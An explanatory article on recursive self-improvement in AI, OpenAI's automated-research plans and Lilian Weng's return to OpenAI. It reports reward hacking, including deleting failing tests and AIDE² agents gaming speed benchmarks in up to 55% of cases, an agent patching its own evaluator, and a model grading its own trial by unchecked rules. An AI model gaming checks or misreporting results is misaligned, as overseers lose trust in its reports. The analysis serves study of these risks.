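# OpenAI's Research on Recursive Self-Improvement and Lilian Weng's Return in July 2026

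## What does recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. For decades the idea was speculation about the far future, but several AI companies, including OpenAI, now pursue it as a research aim. In July 2026 Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, left the start-up she had co-founded and returned to OpenAI to work on using AI systems to build better ones. Companies that use the term RSI disagree about what it means, and how much this work could change depends on the definition.

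### From Good's machine to OpenAI's blueprint

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, set out the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". But even if a machine designs better machines than people can, it remains open how much better they would be and how long each round would take.

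Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea in his work to 2001 and 2007, when he wrote about a "seed AI", and says he defined it as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance at tasks. He published a post titled "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process that can develop other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise, once it is applied to itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely.

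Yudkowsky pictured a program that reads its own source code and rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Today's AI does not fit that description well. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and compares studying it to neuroscience, which finds small mechanisms without fully explaining the whole. An AI system cannot improve its memory just by editing a file. It has to gather data, change training code and run experiments, as human researchers do. This process can still be recursive. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI systems and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

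OpenAI's own definition is broader. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal policy dated 2 June, reports early signs of RSI in current systems and explains the term as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". This doesn't require the acceleration to be self-reinforcing, so a good code-completion tool would qualify. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". OpenAI therefore seems to treat RSI as a matter of degree, with plain acceleration at the low end.

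Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term RSI for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" (*When AI builds itself*), and says it has not reached that point. Fortune (2026) uses a slightly less demanding definition, under which models design and build the next generation with little human intervention. The same work could therefore count as early RSI for OpenAI but not as RSI at all for Anthropic.

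### How a large model is made

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers begin with random weights and improve them in stages.

The longest stage is usually pretraining. The network predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents, and after each batch the training code adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly more accurate. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki describes the result as, to a first approximation, the product of one simple optimisation step that OpenAI repeats on a "hard-to-imagine amount of compute", or computing power.

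Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training makes the patterns behind the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator can be a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person. Salvaggio explains that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from tasks whose answers a computer can check. The scoring rule may not capture quite what its writer intended, so a model can learn to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might delete the test that its program keeps failing.

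Developers also use this stage for alignment, getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to act on acceptable values in new situations. Typically another AI grades the model's behaviour against a written set of principles, and the model is rewarded according to the grade. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case but can be brittle in situations that training did not cover. Good values are also among the harder things to measure, and he says current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones.

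The next stages are evaluation, in which the developer tests what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and deployment, in which people start using it. The users include the developer's own researchers, who use the model to work on its successor. They mostly use it as an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, files and web search. The harness is the software around the model that supplies those tools, along with memory, permissions and a way to check its work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once without them.

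### Where one system can improve the next

The most familiar way for AI to improve AI is through training data. A model can write new training examples or remove bad ones. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that this already happens with models that reason at length before answering.

An AI system can also shape the next model's weights by acting as the evaluator during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues describe methods in which a model supplies its own examples or its own rewards. The gains persist in the weights, but the quality of the training signal limits them, because a model that grades its own work badly will train on its mistakes.

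Optimizing training code is a cleaner test because speed is easy to measure. With each new release, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the figure doesn't represent a speed-up of real training, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

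The harness is ordinary software, so an agent can read and edit it directly. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. A change to the harness takes effect the next time the agent runs, while a change to the training data requires a training run first.

Chips are the slowest route to self-improvement because someone has to manufacture a new chip before any model can use it. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is the basic arithmetic of neural networks, and also found improvements to production chip circuits. Pachocki expects AI to keep improving the hardware it runs on.

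### Three claims that sound alike

The modest claim about recursive self-improvement, that AI does part of the research, is now true. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI reported in September that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

It is a further claim that AI makes research faster. OpenAI calls this research acceleration, and it does not follow from the amount of work that AI does, because the parts that AI has not sped up hold back the whole. Engineers know the point as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

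1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With four-fifths of the work going ten times faster, that comes to about 3.6. Were that four-fifths to take no time at all, the answer would still be only 5. Anthropic has run into the effect already: its engineers merge so much more code that human review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company itself calls almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. OpenAI, too, expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use.

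Self-improvement is recursive only if each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to develop each new model, and an AI assistant cuts that to six. If every later generation also takes six months, research has sped up once and then continued at the higher speed. In a recursive process, the model that arrives after six months does more than the previous model could to speed up development of the next one. Development time need not actually fall, since the remaining problems may get harder at the same time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the line between ordinary acceleration and self-amplifying growth at the point where the models' growing ability to speed up research outpaces the rising difficulty of the problems.

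Claims that an agent has improved itself are easy to confuse with claims that it has become better at improving itself, because a bug-fixing benchmark can't distinguish the two. For example, a hypothetical coding agent repairs four bugs in ten, then rewrites part of its harness and repairs six. Its next rewrite may be no better than the last, because fixing faults in other people's programs and finding what limits its own are different skills. A second agent makes the same gain, but it also now needs only twenty attempts to find a useful change to its own code, down from fifty.

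Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveyed the types of self-improving software. *ReSI* (2026) summarises his three categories as self-modification, in which a program changes its own code; self-improvement within a fixed algorithm; and recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better at optimising the versions after it.

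### An agent that rewrote its harness

More than twenty years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct, so later systems make a change, measure the result and keep what scores well. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on AI engineering problems with a fixed dollar budget for each, so it cannot improve its score by spending more. In the outer loop, another agent reads the first agent's code and proposes a rewrite, which is kept only if the rewritten agent scores higher on data hidden from it.

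Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The original agent always built on its best attempt so far and reread the full record of its past attempts. Among other changes, the winning agent kept several approaches open and worked from short summaries of its past attempts. It matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks.

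The final agent also cheated less. The researchers had each agent speed up small programs for graphics chips, which were scored in isolation. They then put the programs into real training runs to see whether the speedup held up. The original agent had reward hacked in 55% of the 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the production agent in 39%. Nothing in the loop had selected against cheating, and the researchers cannot say which rewrites reduced it.

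Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. This is a generous use of the term, since the human-built production agent, running on a single Claude model, did all the rewriting throughout the eight days. It improved another agent without changing itself. To find out whether an improved agent is also a better improver, the researchers ran an "ignition test". They put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The discovered agent's final grade averaged 0.780, against 0.782 for the production agent. The discovered agent may have reached that level sooner, after roughly 20 steps rather than 40, but three runs are too few to tell, and more would have cost too much. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

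People also chose the tasks and the grading rule for AIDE². Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the criteria or the mechanism for improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe the bounded kind. AIDE² did once make a harmless change to part of its evaluator. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the agent patched the script.

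Judging the results is still the hard part. In July, Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. He spoke to Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that a system may stop improving after one round if it cannot tell whether its latest change was good or bad.

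## Who is Lilian Weng, and what was she hired to do?

OpenAI rehired Weng at the end of July 2026, after an earlier stint of nearly seven years. Yang, who shares her interest in self-improvement, was also heading for the company that month. OpenAI has confirmed that Weng leads a team that works to speed up the company's own research, including its work on RSI. It has disclosed little else about the role.

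### From a robot hand to Safety Systems

According to ifeng's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, Weng studied information management at Peking University and then earned a doctorate at Indiana University Bloomington, where she worked on complex networks and how information spreads through social networks. Before joining OpenAI, she was a data scientist at Dropbox and a machine-learning engineer at Affirm, a lending company. The Org's *Lilian Weng*, a career profile, dates her arrival at OpenAI to February 2018.

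OpenAI put Weng on its robotics team, whose Dactyl project aimed to make a humanlike robot hand solve a Rubik's cube. The researchers used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train the network that controlled the hand. They kept varying simulated conditions, such as friction and the size of the cube, so that the real hand would be one more variation. The method needed no real-world training data, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). The work took two years, and ifeng counts Weng among the core contributors.

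In 2021, as OpenAI concentrated on its GPT language models, Weng began leading its applied AI research team. The team built test data for harmful content, classifiers to detect it, and methods for reducing unsafe answers. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, she brought together the Safety Systems team, which covered model behaviour, safety evaluations, content moderation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. By the time she left, the team had more than 80 people and had worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the voice features and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

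Her responsibilities grew further in her last months at OpenAI. In July 2024 she took over the preparedness team from Aleksander Madry, whom the company had reassigned. Business Insider's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI* describes the team's task as guarding against major risks from the company's most advanced models, and the change as part of an effort to consolidate safety research under her. She also sat on the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. Given these roles, "former head of safety" is a fair but loose description.

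OpenAI promoted her to vice president in August 2024. The Org lists her title as VP of Research, Safety, which is close to Business Insider's version. That November she announced she was leaving, writing that after seven years she was ready to explore something new. Her farewell letter didn't complain about safety policy, management or commercial pressure. Huxiu concludes that nothing in the public record supports the claim that she left over a quarrel about safety. That seems right, though people often keep such letters polite whatever their reasons for leaving.

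### Co-founder at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with Weng, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch as co-founders. The founders wanted to make advanced AI easier to understand, customise and use. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, then one of the largest first funding rounds for a start-up.

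While Weng was at Thinking Machines, the company released Tinker, a service for training and adapting models, and a preview of models that take in live audio, video and text. It then released Inkling, the first model it had trained itself and whose weights anyone could download. Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion of them at a time. The company never published how its founders divided their duties, so it is unclear which of these projects Weng led.

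Weng's interests are easier to follow because she writes long technical surveys on her personal blog, Lil'Log. *Why We Think*, published in 2025, covers how models benefit from spending more computation on reasoning before they answer, and whether they can correct their own mistakes. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, published on 4 July 2026, is about how AI systems might improve through changes to their harnesses. According to ifeng, the subject of that essay became her job three weeks later. The two do overlap, but neither Weng nor OpenAI has said that the essay led to the offer. Huxiu more cautiously treats the posts as evidence of her interests, which may differ from what her employer was working on.

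### The exit and the return, 27 to 29 July 2026

Weng published her farewell note to colleagues on X on Monday 27 July. She wrote that she had been ill more often and more severely in the past seven months than at any other time in her life, but did not name a diagnosis. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* quotes her as saying that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had tried to take sick leave while her colleagues were rushing to finish Inkling, but felt guilty throughout. She also considered staying in a smaller role, but decided against it because she would feel she was doing a bad job if she could not give it all her energy.

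In the note, Weng wrote that she still loved AI and enjoyed reading new research papers. She wanted her next job to be "more predictable" and "scoped", meaning clearly limited, and she did not want to be a co-founder again. Murati replied that she would miss Weng and was glad she was putting her health first.

Her last working day at Thinking Machines was Tuesday 28 July. By Wednesday 29 July, The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that she was going back to OpenAI to work on RSI. OpenAI confirmed to Business Insider and TechCrunch that day that she was returning.

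Some outlets put one day between Weng's exit and her return, and others put two, because they count from different events. OpenAI's confirmation came two days after she posted her note on X and one day after her last day at work. X includes the time of posting in each post's identification number, which places Weng's post at noon on Monday in California. It was already Tuesday in Beijing, which would explain why ifeng dates the note to the 28th. The Next Web also dates her announcement to Tuesday, although its headline counts two days. The time of OpenAI's confirmation is also fairly certain, because the Chinese financial site CFi.CN carried it at 06:11 on Thursday, Beijing time, which was mid-afternoon on Wednesday in California.

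Companies rarely complete a senior hire in two days, so Weng had probably been talking to OpenAI before she published the note. Neither has said when the talks began, but Weng wrote that she had been considering her position for months.

The Next Web doubts that work on RSI is the calmer job she had asked for, because AI companies are competing so fiercely over it. However, her note was mainly about the open-ended duties of a founder, who answers for hiring, fundraising and strategy as well as research. A research post at an established company could spare her most of that and still be demanding. Nobody outside OpenAI knows her hours or what arrangements she has made for her health.

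### What OpenAI has confirmed about the job

Weng rejoined OpenAI "to work on recursive self-improvement", according to The Next Web. Other outlets, which relayed more of what OpenAI told reporters, agree that she leads a team.

Reports differ on the team's purpose. CFi.CN's *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Weng will lead a high-level team to accelerate the company's internal research, particularly on RSI. One Huxiu article says the team supports work across OpenAI's research, with RSI as one part of it. Another, *翁荔回归OpenAI，英伟达押注Ilya，AI 大牛要用“AI 造AI* (2026), similarly describes a team that speeds up internal research and takes part in OpenAI's exploration of RSI. ifeng describes the team only as focused on RSI, as does Ramesh's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (2026) in the American Bazaar.

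These accounts all appear to come from what OpenAI told the press on 29 July, so they are not independent. Most are in Chinese, so their exact wording is weak evidence. Even "high-level" could refer to the seniority of the team's members or to the breadth of its work. But the more detailed accounts all describe the team's general purpose as speeding up OpenAI's internal research, with RSI as one part of that. A team with that purpose might spend much of its time building better tools for OpenAI's researchers, which would count as research acceleration but not necessarily as RSI.

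It is also unclear whether OpenAI created the team for her. Ramesh calls the role "newly created" but gives no source. The wider effort began before she arrived, because OpenAI had already set its target of an automated research intern for September 2026.

Weng's only title at OpenAI on public record is "Member of Technical Staff", which appears in LMSYS's speaker list for its summit on open AI software in San Francisco on 12 and 13 November. An earlier version of the list had her as co-founder of Thinking Machines, so the organisers must have changed the entry after she moved. The title indicates little about her rank. *SGLang Summit 2026*, published by LMSYS, gives the same title to Ruoming Pang, who once ran the team that built Apple's AI models. Weng could lead a team with that title, but it does not show that she has returned as a vice president.

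As of early December 2026, there was no public account of whom Weng reports to, how many people work for her or what her team has produced. OpenAI had also not said whether she has any formal responsibility for safety this time. ifeng's claim that she will build an assembly line on which GPT models evolve and multiply by themselves is the outlet's own extrapolation. Huxiu's more modest reading, that OpenAI wants to turn scattered tools and experiments into an organised programme across its research teams, is plausible but also commentary.

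### The founders who left, and the rivals who are hiring

Weng was the fourth of the six Thinking Machines founders to leave within a year. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, announced the three hires on X.

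Zoph's departure was much less friendly than Weng's. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him, whereas Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati he was thinking of leaving and that she fired him two days later. Simo also said that OpenAI had been arranging the hiring for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Soumith Chintala took over as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*.

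By May 2026, 13 of the start-up's 42 founding members had left, so Weng's exit brought the total to at least 14. Only Murati and Schulman, the chief scientist, remain from the original six. OpenAI has rehired three of the four who left, so Weng's return looks less surprising than the two-day interval made it seem.

Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) gives several reasons why AI founders leave so readily. Many are researchers at heart, and the leading companies build such similar products that moving between them hardly changes the work. Founders can also sell some of their shares early, so they have less reason to stay until the company succeeds. Weng's wish to keep doing research without being a founder fits the first reason, but her illness is reason enough to leave. Nothing in her note suggests that money played a part.

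Several other companies want people for the same kind of work. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that Richard Socher, Salesforce's former head of AI research, founded with seven others. Three of the seven, Josh Tobin, Jeff Clune and Tim Shi, had worked at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company was six months old and had fewer than 30 employees, but it had raised over $650 million at a valuation above $4 billion. It had also hired Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and was a research director at Google for 25 years. Socher expected the technology to take years. A similarly named start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, has much the same goal and is also worth about $4 billion.

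Anthropic is also pursuing RSI and competes with OpenAI for the best-known researchers. In July, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) treats both moves as part of a general competition for talent, and neither is known to be related to self-improvement.

The companies bid so high partly because many researchers expect the first laboratory to reach RSI to get far ahead of the rest. In July The Information called this idea "takeoff", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that other laboratories could hardly catch up. This belief can drive up salaries even if it is wrong. The people receiving these offers also worry that their skills will lose value as AI takes over more of the work, and Axios found that some think they have only a short time to earn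 such high pay. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has predicted that its researchers will soon spend as much on Codex, the company's coding agent, as OpenAI spends on hiring them.

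## What is OpenAI trying to build, and what do its agents do today?

OpenAI announced a timetable for automating its own research nine months before Weng came back. Its agents now write code, monitor training runs and track down faults for most of its researchers. People still choose the research questions and make the expensive decisions.

### The intern and the researcher

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki said in a livestream on 28 October 2025 that they wanted to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. By "AI researcher", Pachocki meant software that would do the research itself, "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Altman was cautious about the September 2026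 date, calling it "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

Accounts differ on how independent the 2028 system would be. The Decoder, an AI news site, described it as fully autonomous and capable of running its own research projects. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, also wrote of full automation. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a system that would work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. That sounds less ambitious, but The Decoder was paraphrasing, so OpenAI may not have changed its plans.

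OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works "under human direction" on well-defined research tasks, some of them large enough to keep a skilled person busy for a few days. The company doesn't explain the difference between direction and supervision. In ordinary usage, someone who directs an intern picks the task and describes a good result, while a supervisor checks work that the researcher has planned. If OpenAI means the same, moving from one goal to the next would mainly change who decides what to investigate.

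### Did the intern pass a test?

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern "according to our measurements". It did not name a benchmark, a passing score or an outside evaluator, and it did not identify a specific model as the intern. The definition appeared in the same post as the result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment.

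Most of those measurements concern how heavily researchers use agents. The closest thing to a test is an analysis of real working sessions, in which OpenAI had an AI agent estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent doing it had succeeded. The analysis counted only tasks whose outcome could be established. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, the longest tasks the post discusses would take a person four to eight hours, while the definition covers tasks of a few days. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, though this is compatible with an intern who works under direction.

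The announcement is therefore believable for tasks that fit into a day, but OpenAI has shown much less evidence for longer ones. The goal is easier than it sounds because it covers only "well-defined" tasks. Research often starts with a vague suspicion, which someone has to turn into a task with a clear endpoint before the intern can begin. The definition also doesn't require the system to learn on the job, as a human intern would over a summer.

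### Why OpenAI puts its research into this

Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research moving forward".

He compares the decision to one OpenAI made around 2017. Several projects had improved steadily as they used more computing power, so the company sought far more than it had planned for and focused on a few lines of research that could use it. Pachocki calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". A laboratory can buy chips faster than it can find and train good researchers, so if agents can do research, it can add research labour more quickly by buying chips.

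Pachocki says OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics by focusing on the subject, but it doesn't prioritize this because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Building an automated researcher is also the first of three priorities that he and Altman have set for the company, ahead of spreading the benefits of scientific progress and giving everyone a personal AI.

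The argument depends on what other companies do. If automated research gives a large advantage and Anthropic pursues it, OpenAI would fall behind by holding back, but no company would lose its place if they all held back. Pachocki recognizes this difficulty. He writes that the current path leads to greatly accelerated deep learning research and that everyone needs to make a conscious choice about it, but he does not claim that this is the right course for researchers collectively, especially in the short term. He also hopes that automated researchers will work on alignment, which is a separate argument from staying ahead.

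It is also an assumption that agents will do the parts of research that keep a laboratory ahead. A company could automate most of its coding and still depend on a few people for its most important ideas.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex coding agent, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Its developers used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. This is possible because a model is usable long before it is finished.

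Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run and track patterns throughout. The agent proposed fixes and built applications that showed how the model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness. When users ran into strange faults, it helped find bugs in how the software presented information to the model. It also identified why the system rarely reused results it had already computed.

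One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did per user instruction. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how much progress it made. It applied the rules to all the session logs from the trial and wrote a report. According to the report, people were happier with the new model because it understood them better and made more progress with fewer questions. The researcher asked the question and the model did everything else, which is close to what OpenAI later called an intern. The model was also assessing itself by rules it had written, and OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone checked those rules against a sample of the conversations.

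Some headlines that day said Codex had built itself, which Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls an overstatement, since other software companies already used AI for deployment, debugging and test results. OpenAI did not say that the model had chosen its own training method or decided what it should be good at. Some of the work GPT-5.3-Codex did came too late to affect its weights, such as adjusting the number of chips in service during the launch to keep the product running as traffic rose and fell. Because Codex is the name of the whole product, earlier models may have done part of the work.

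OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the model did not reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. So OpenAI considered the model very useful in developing itself but not capable enough to require the framework's self-improvement safeguards. The announcement describes "powerful acceleration" but does not estimate how much time the model saved.

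### Six phases of research

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the median user in the company's research department was producing 56 times as much output with Codex as in November 2025. To find out what this output was for, OpenAI needed a way to divide up research.

It borrowed one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI laboratories, with more than sixty tasks in six phases. Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming and calls it a first attempt.

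OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, into these phases. The number of tokens grew in every phase between January and August 2026. But the volume of text is a poor guide to its importance. For example, a one-sentence recommendation to cancel a program may matter more than the thousands of lines of code written for it.

The first phase, *decide*, covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. People do nearly all of this at OpenAI. The company says that people set its research priorities, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of agent output in August, although that share is weak evidence by itself because plans are short.

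The *design* phase turns a question into a research idea and a specification that someone can build. OpenAI has published little about how many of its ideas come from agents, but it says people judge which to pursue. Eight AI researchers told Epoch AI in 2024 that they came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time implementing them. If the same is true at OpenAI, agents can save researchers many hours without supplying any ideas.

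Those hours go mostly into the *build* phase, which produces code and datasets. In January, code for research and its infrastructure was the largest category of agent output, and it has grown since. The quality is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's November report that agents failed about three-quarters of their tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. People say what the code should do and step in when an agent goes wrong.

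Agents do better in the *run* phase. Epoch AI divides it into watching training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service reliable for users. Monitoring was among the categories that grew notably by August, and agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks in the November figures. The work suits them because a training run continues day and night and most of its warning signs appear as numbers and error messages. People decide whether to enlarge or pause a run.

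OpenAI's researchers also say that agents are very good at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Fortune reported that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's post mentions only one. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Better infrastructure could explain part of the decline. Still, agents save researchers time even if they are no better than colleagues, because a researcher can ask one at midnight instead of waiting for office hours.

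In the *analyse* phase, researchers work out what experimental results mean and how models behave once people use them. GPT-5.3-Codex's report on its own trial is an example. During the same trial, a data scientist worked with the model on results that looked counter-intuitive, and the model summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. OpenAI says people judge which results to pursue, but an agent that summarises the results can still influence that judgement through what it includes.

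The last phase, *communicate*, covers reporting findings, giving feedback, and passing on progress and decisions. OpenAI has published the least about this phase. Epoch AI suggests that some of these tasks may never need automating, because AI systems could share findings with one another without writing memos.

Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0, where nobody uses AI, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. OpenAI adopted the phases but gave no ratings of its own. Based on OpenAI's definition, the intern seems to be at about level 3 or 4 on tasks in the middle phases. An automated researcher under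 human supervision would have to reach level 4 in deciding and designing as well. The fully autonomous researcher that The Decoder described would be at level 5.

### One improvement, from idea to main training run

A made-up example shows how work passes between people and agents. A researcher suspects that part of pretraining is wasted on garbled web pages and wants to try a stricter filter. She decides the idea is worth a few days and a small amount of computing time.

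An agent searches the records of earlier experiments for similar attempts and drafts a plan. The plan is to train two small models with the same amount of computing power, one on the usual data and one on the filtered data, and compare their pretraining loss on text neither has seen. The researcher approves the plan. The agent writes the filter, adapts the training code and starts both runs. One crashes overnight. The agent reads the logs, finds that a machine ran out of memory, and restarts the run from its last saved state.

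By morning the filtered data appears to have cut the loss by 3%. The researcher thinks this is too good for such a small change and asks the agent to look for a mistake. The agent finds that its code also removed garbled pages from the test text, which made the new model's test easier. When both models are tested on the same text, the improvement is only 0.5%. Without her question, the agent would have reported the 3% improvement. In OpenAI's statistics, the question would count as an intervention.

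The smaller gain may still be worth having, but an improvement in a small model can disappear in a larger one, so the agent repeats the comparison with larger models. It also checks whether the filter removes useful text that only looks garbled, such as computer code. It then draws the graphs and writes up the results.

A person at OpenAI makes the remaining decision, which is whether to include the filter in a main training run. Such a run uses a vast number of chips and combines many changes, some of which may interfere with one another. That person has to weigh the filter against other proposals, and a mistake would be expensive.

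The agent did nearly all the typing in this example. The researcher chose the question, approved the plan, doubted a result and left a colleague with a decision to make. The coding may have taken an afternoon instead of a week, but the test runs need as much computing time as before. OpenAI says a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

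### AI-proposed changes to chips

OpenAI's models have also changed the design of the chips that AI runs on. These results are easier to check than those of most research because engineers can measure a circuit's size, speed and power use.

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom for inference. When the two companies unveiled it in June, OpenAI (2026) said that the chip had gone from design to production in nine months and that OpenAI's models had sped up the work. In August, OpenAI added that earlier models had helped design the chip and get it working, and that its latest models were helping engineers optimise and program it.

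The models redesigned small arithmetic circuits, and a technical report that OpenAI published on 18 November describes the changes. A chip repeats these circuits many times, so a modest saving in each one adds up. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), an article on the ifeng portal (凤凰网), reports that one new multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two, and that a new adder saved about the same area and was no slower.

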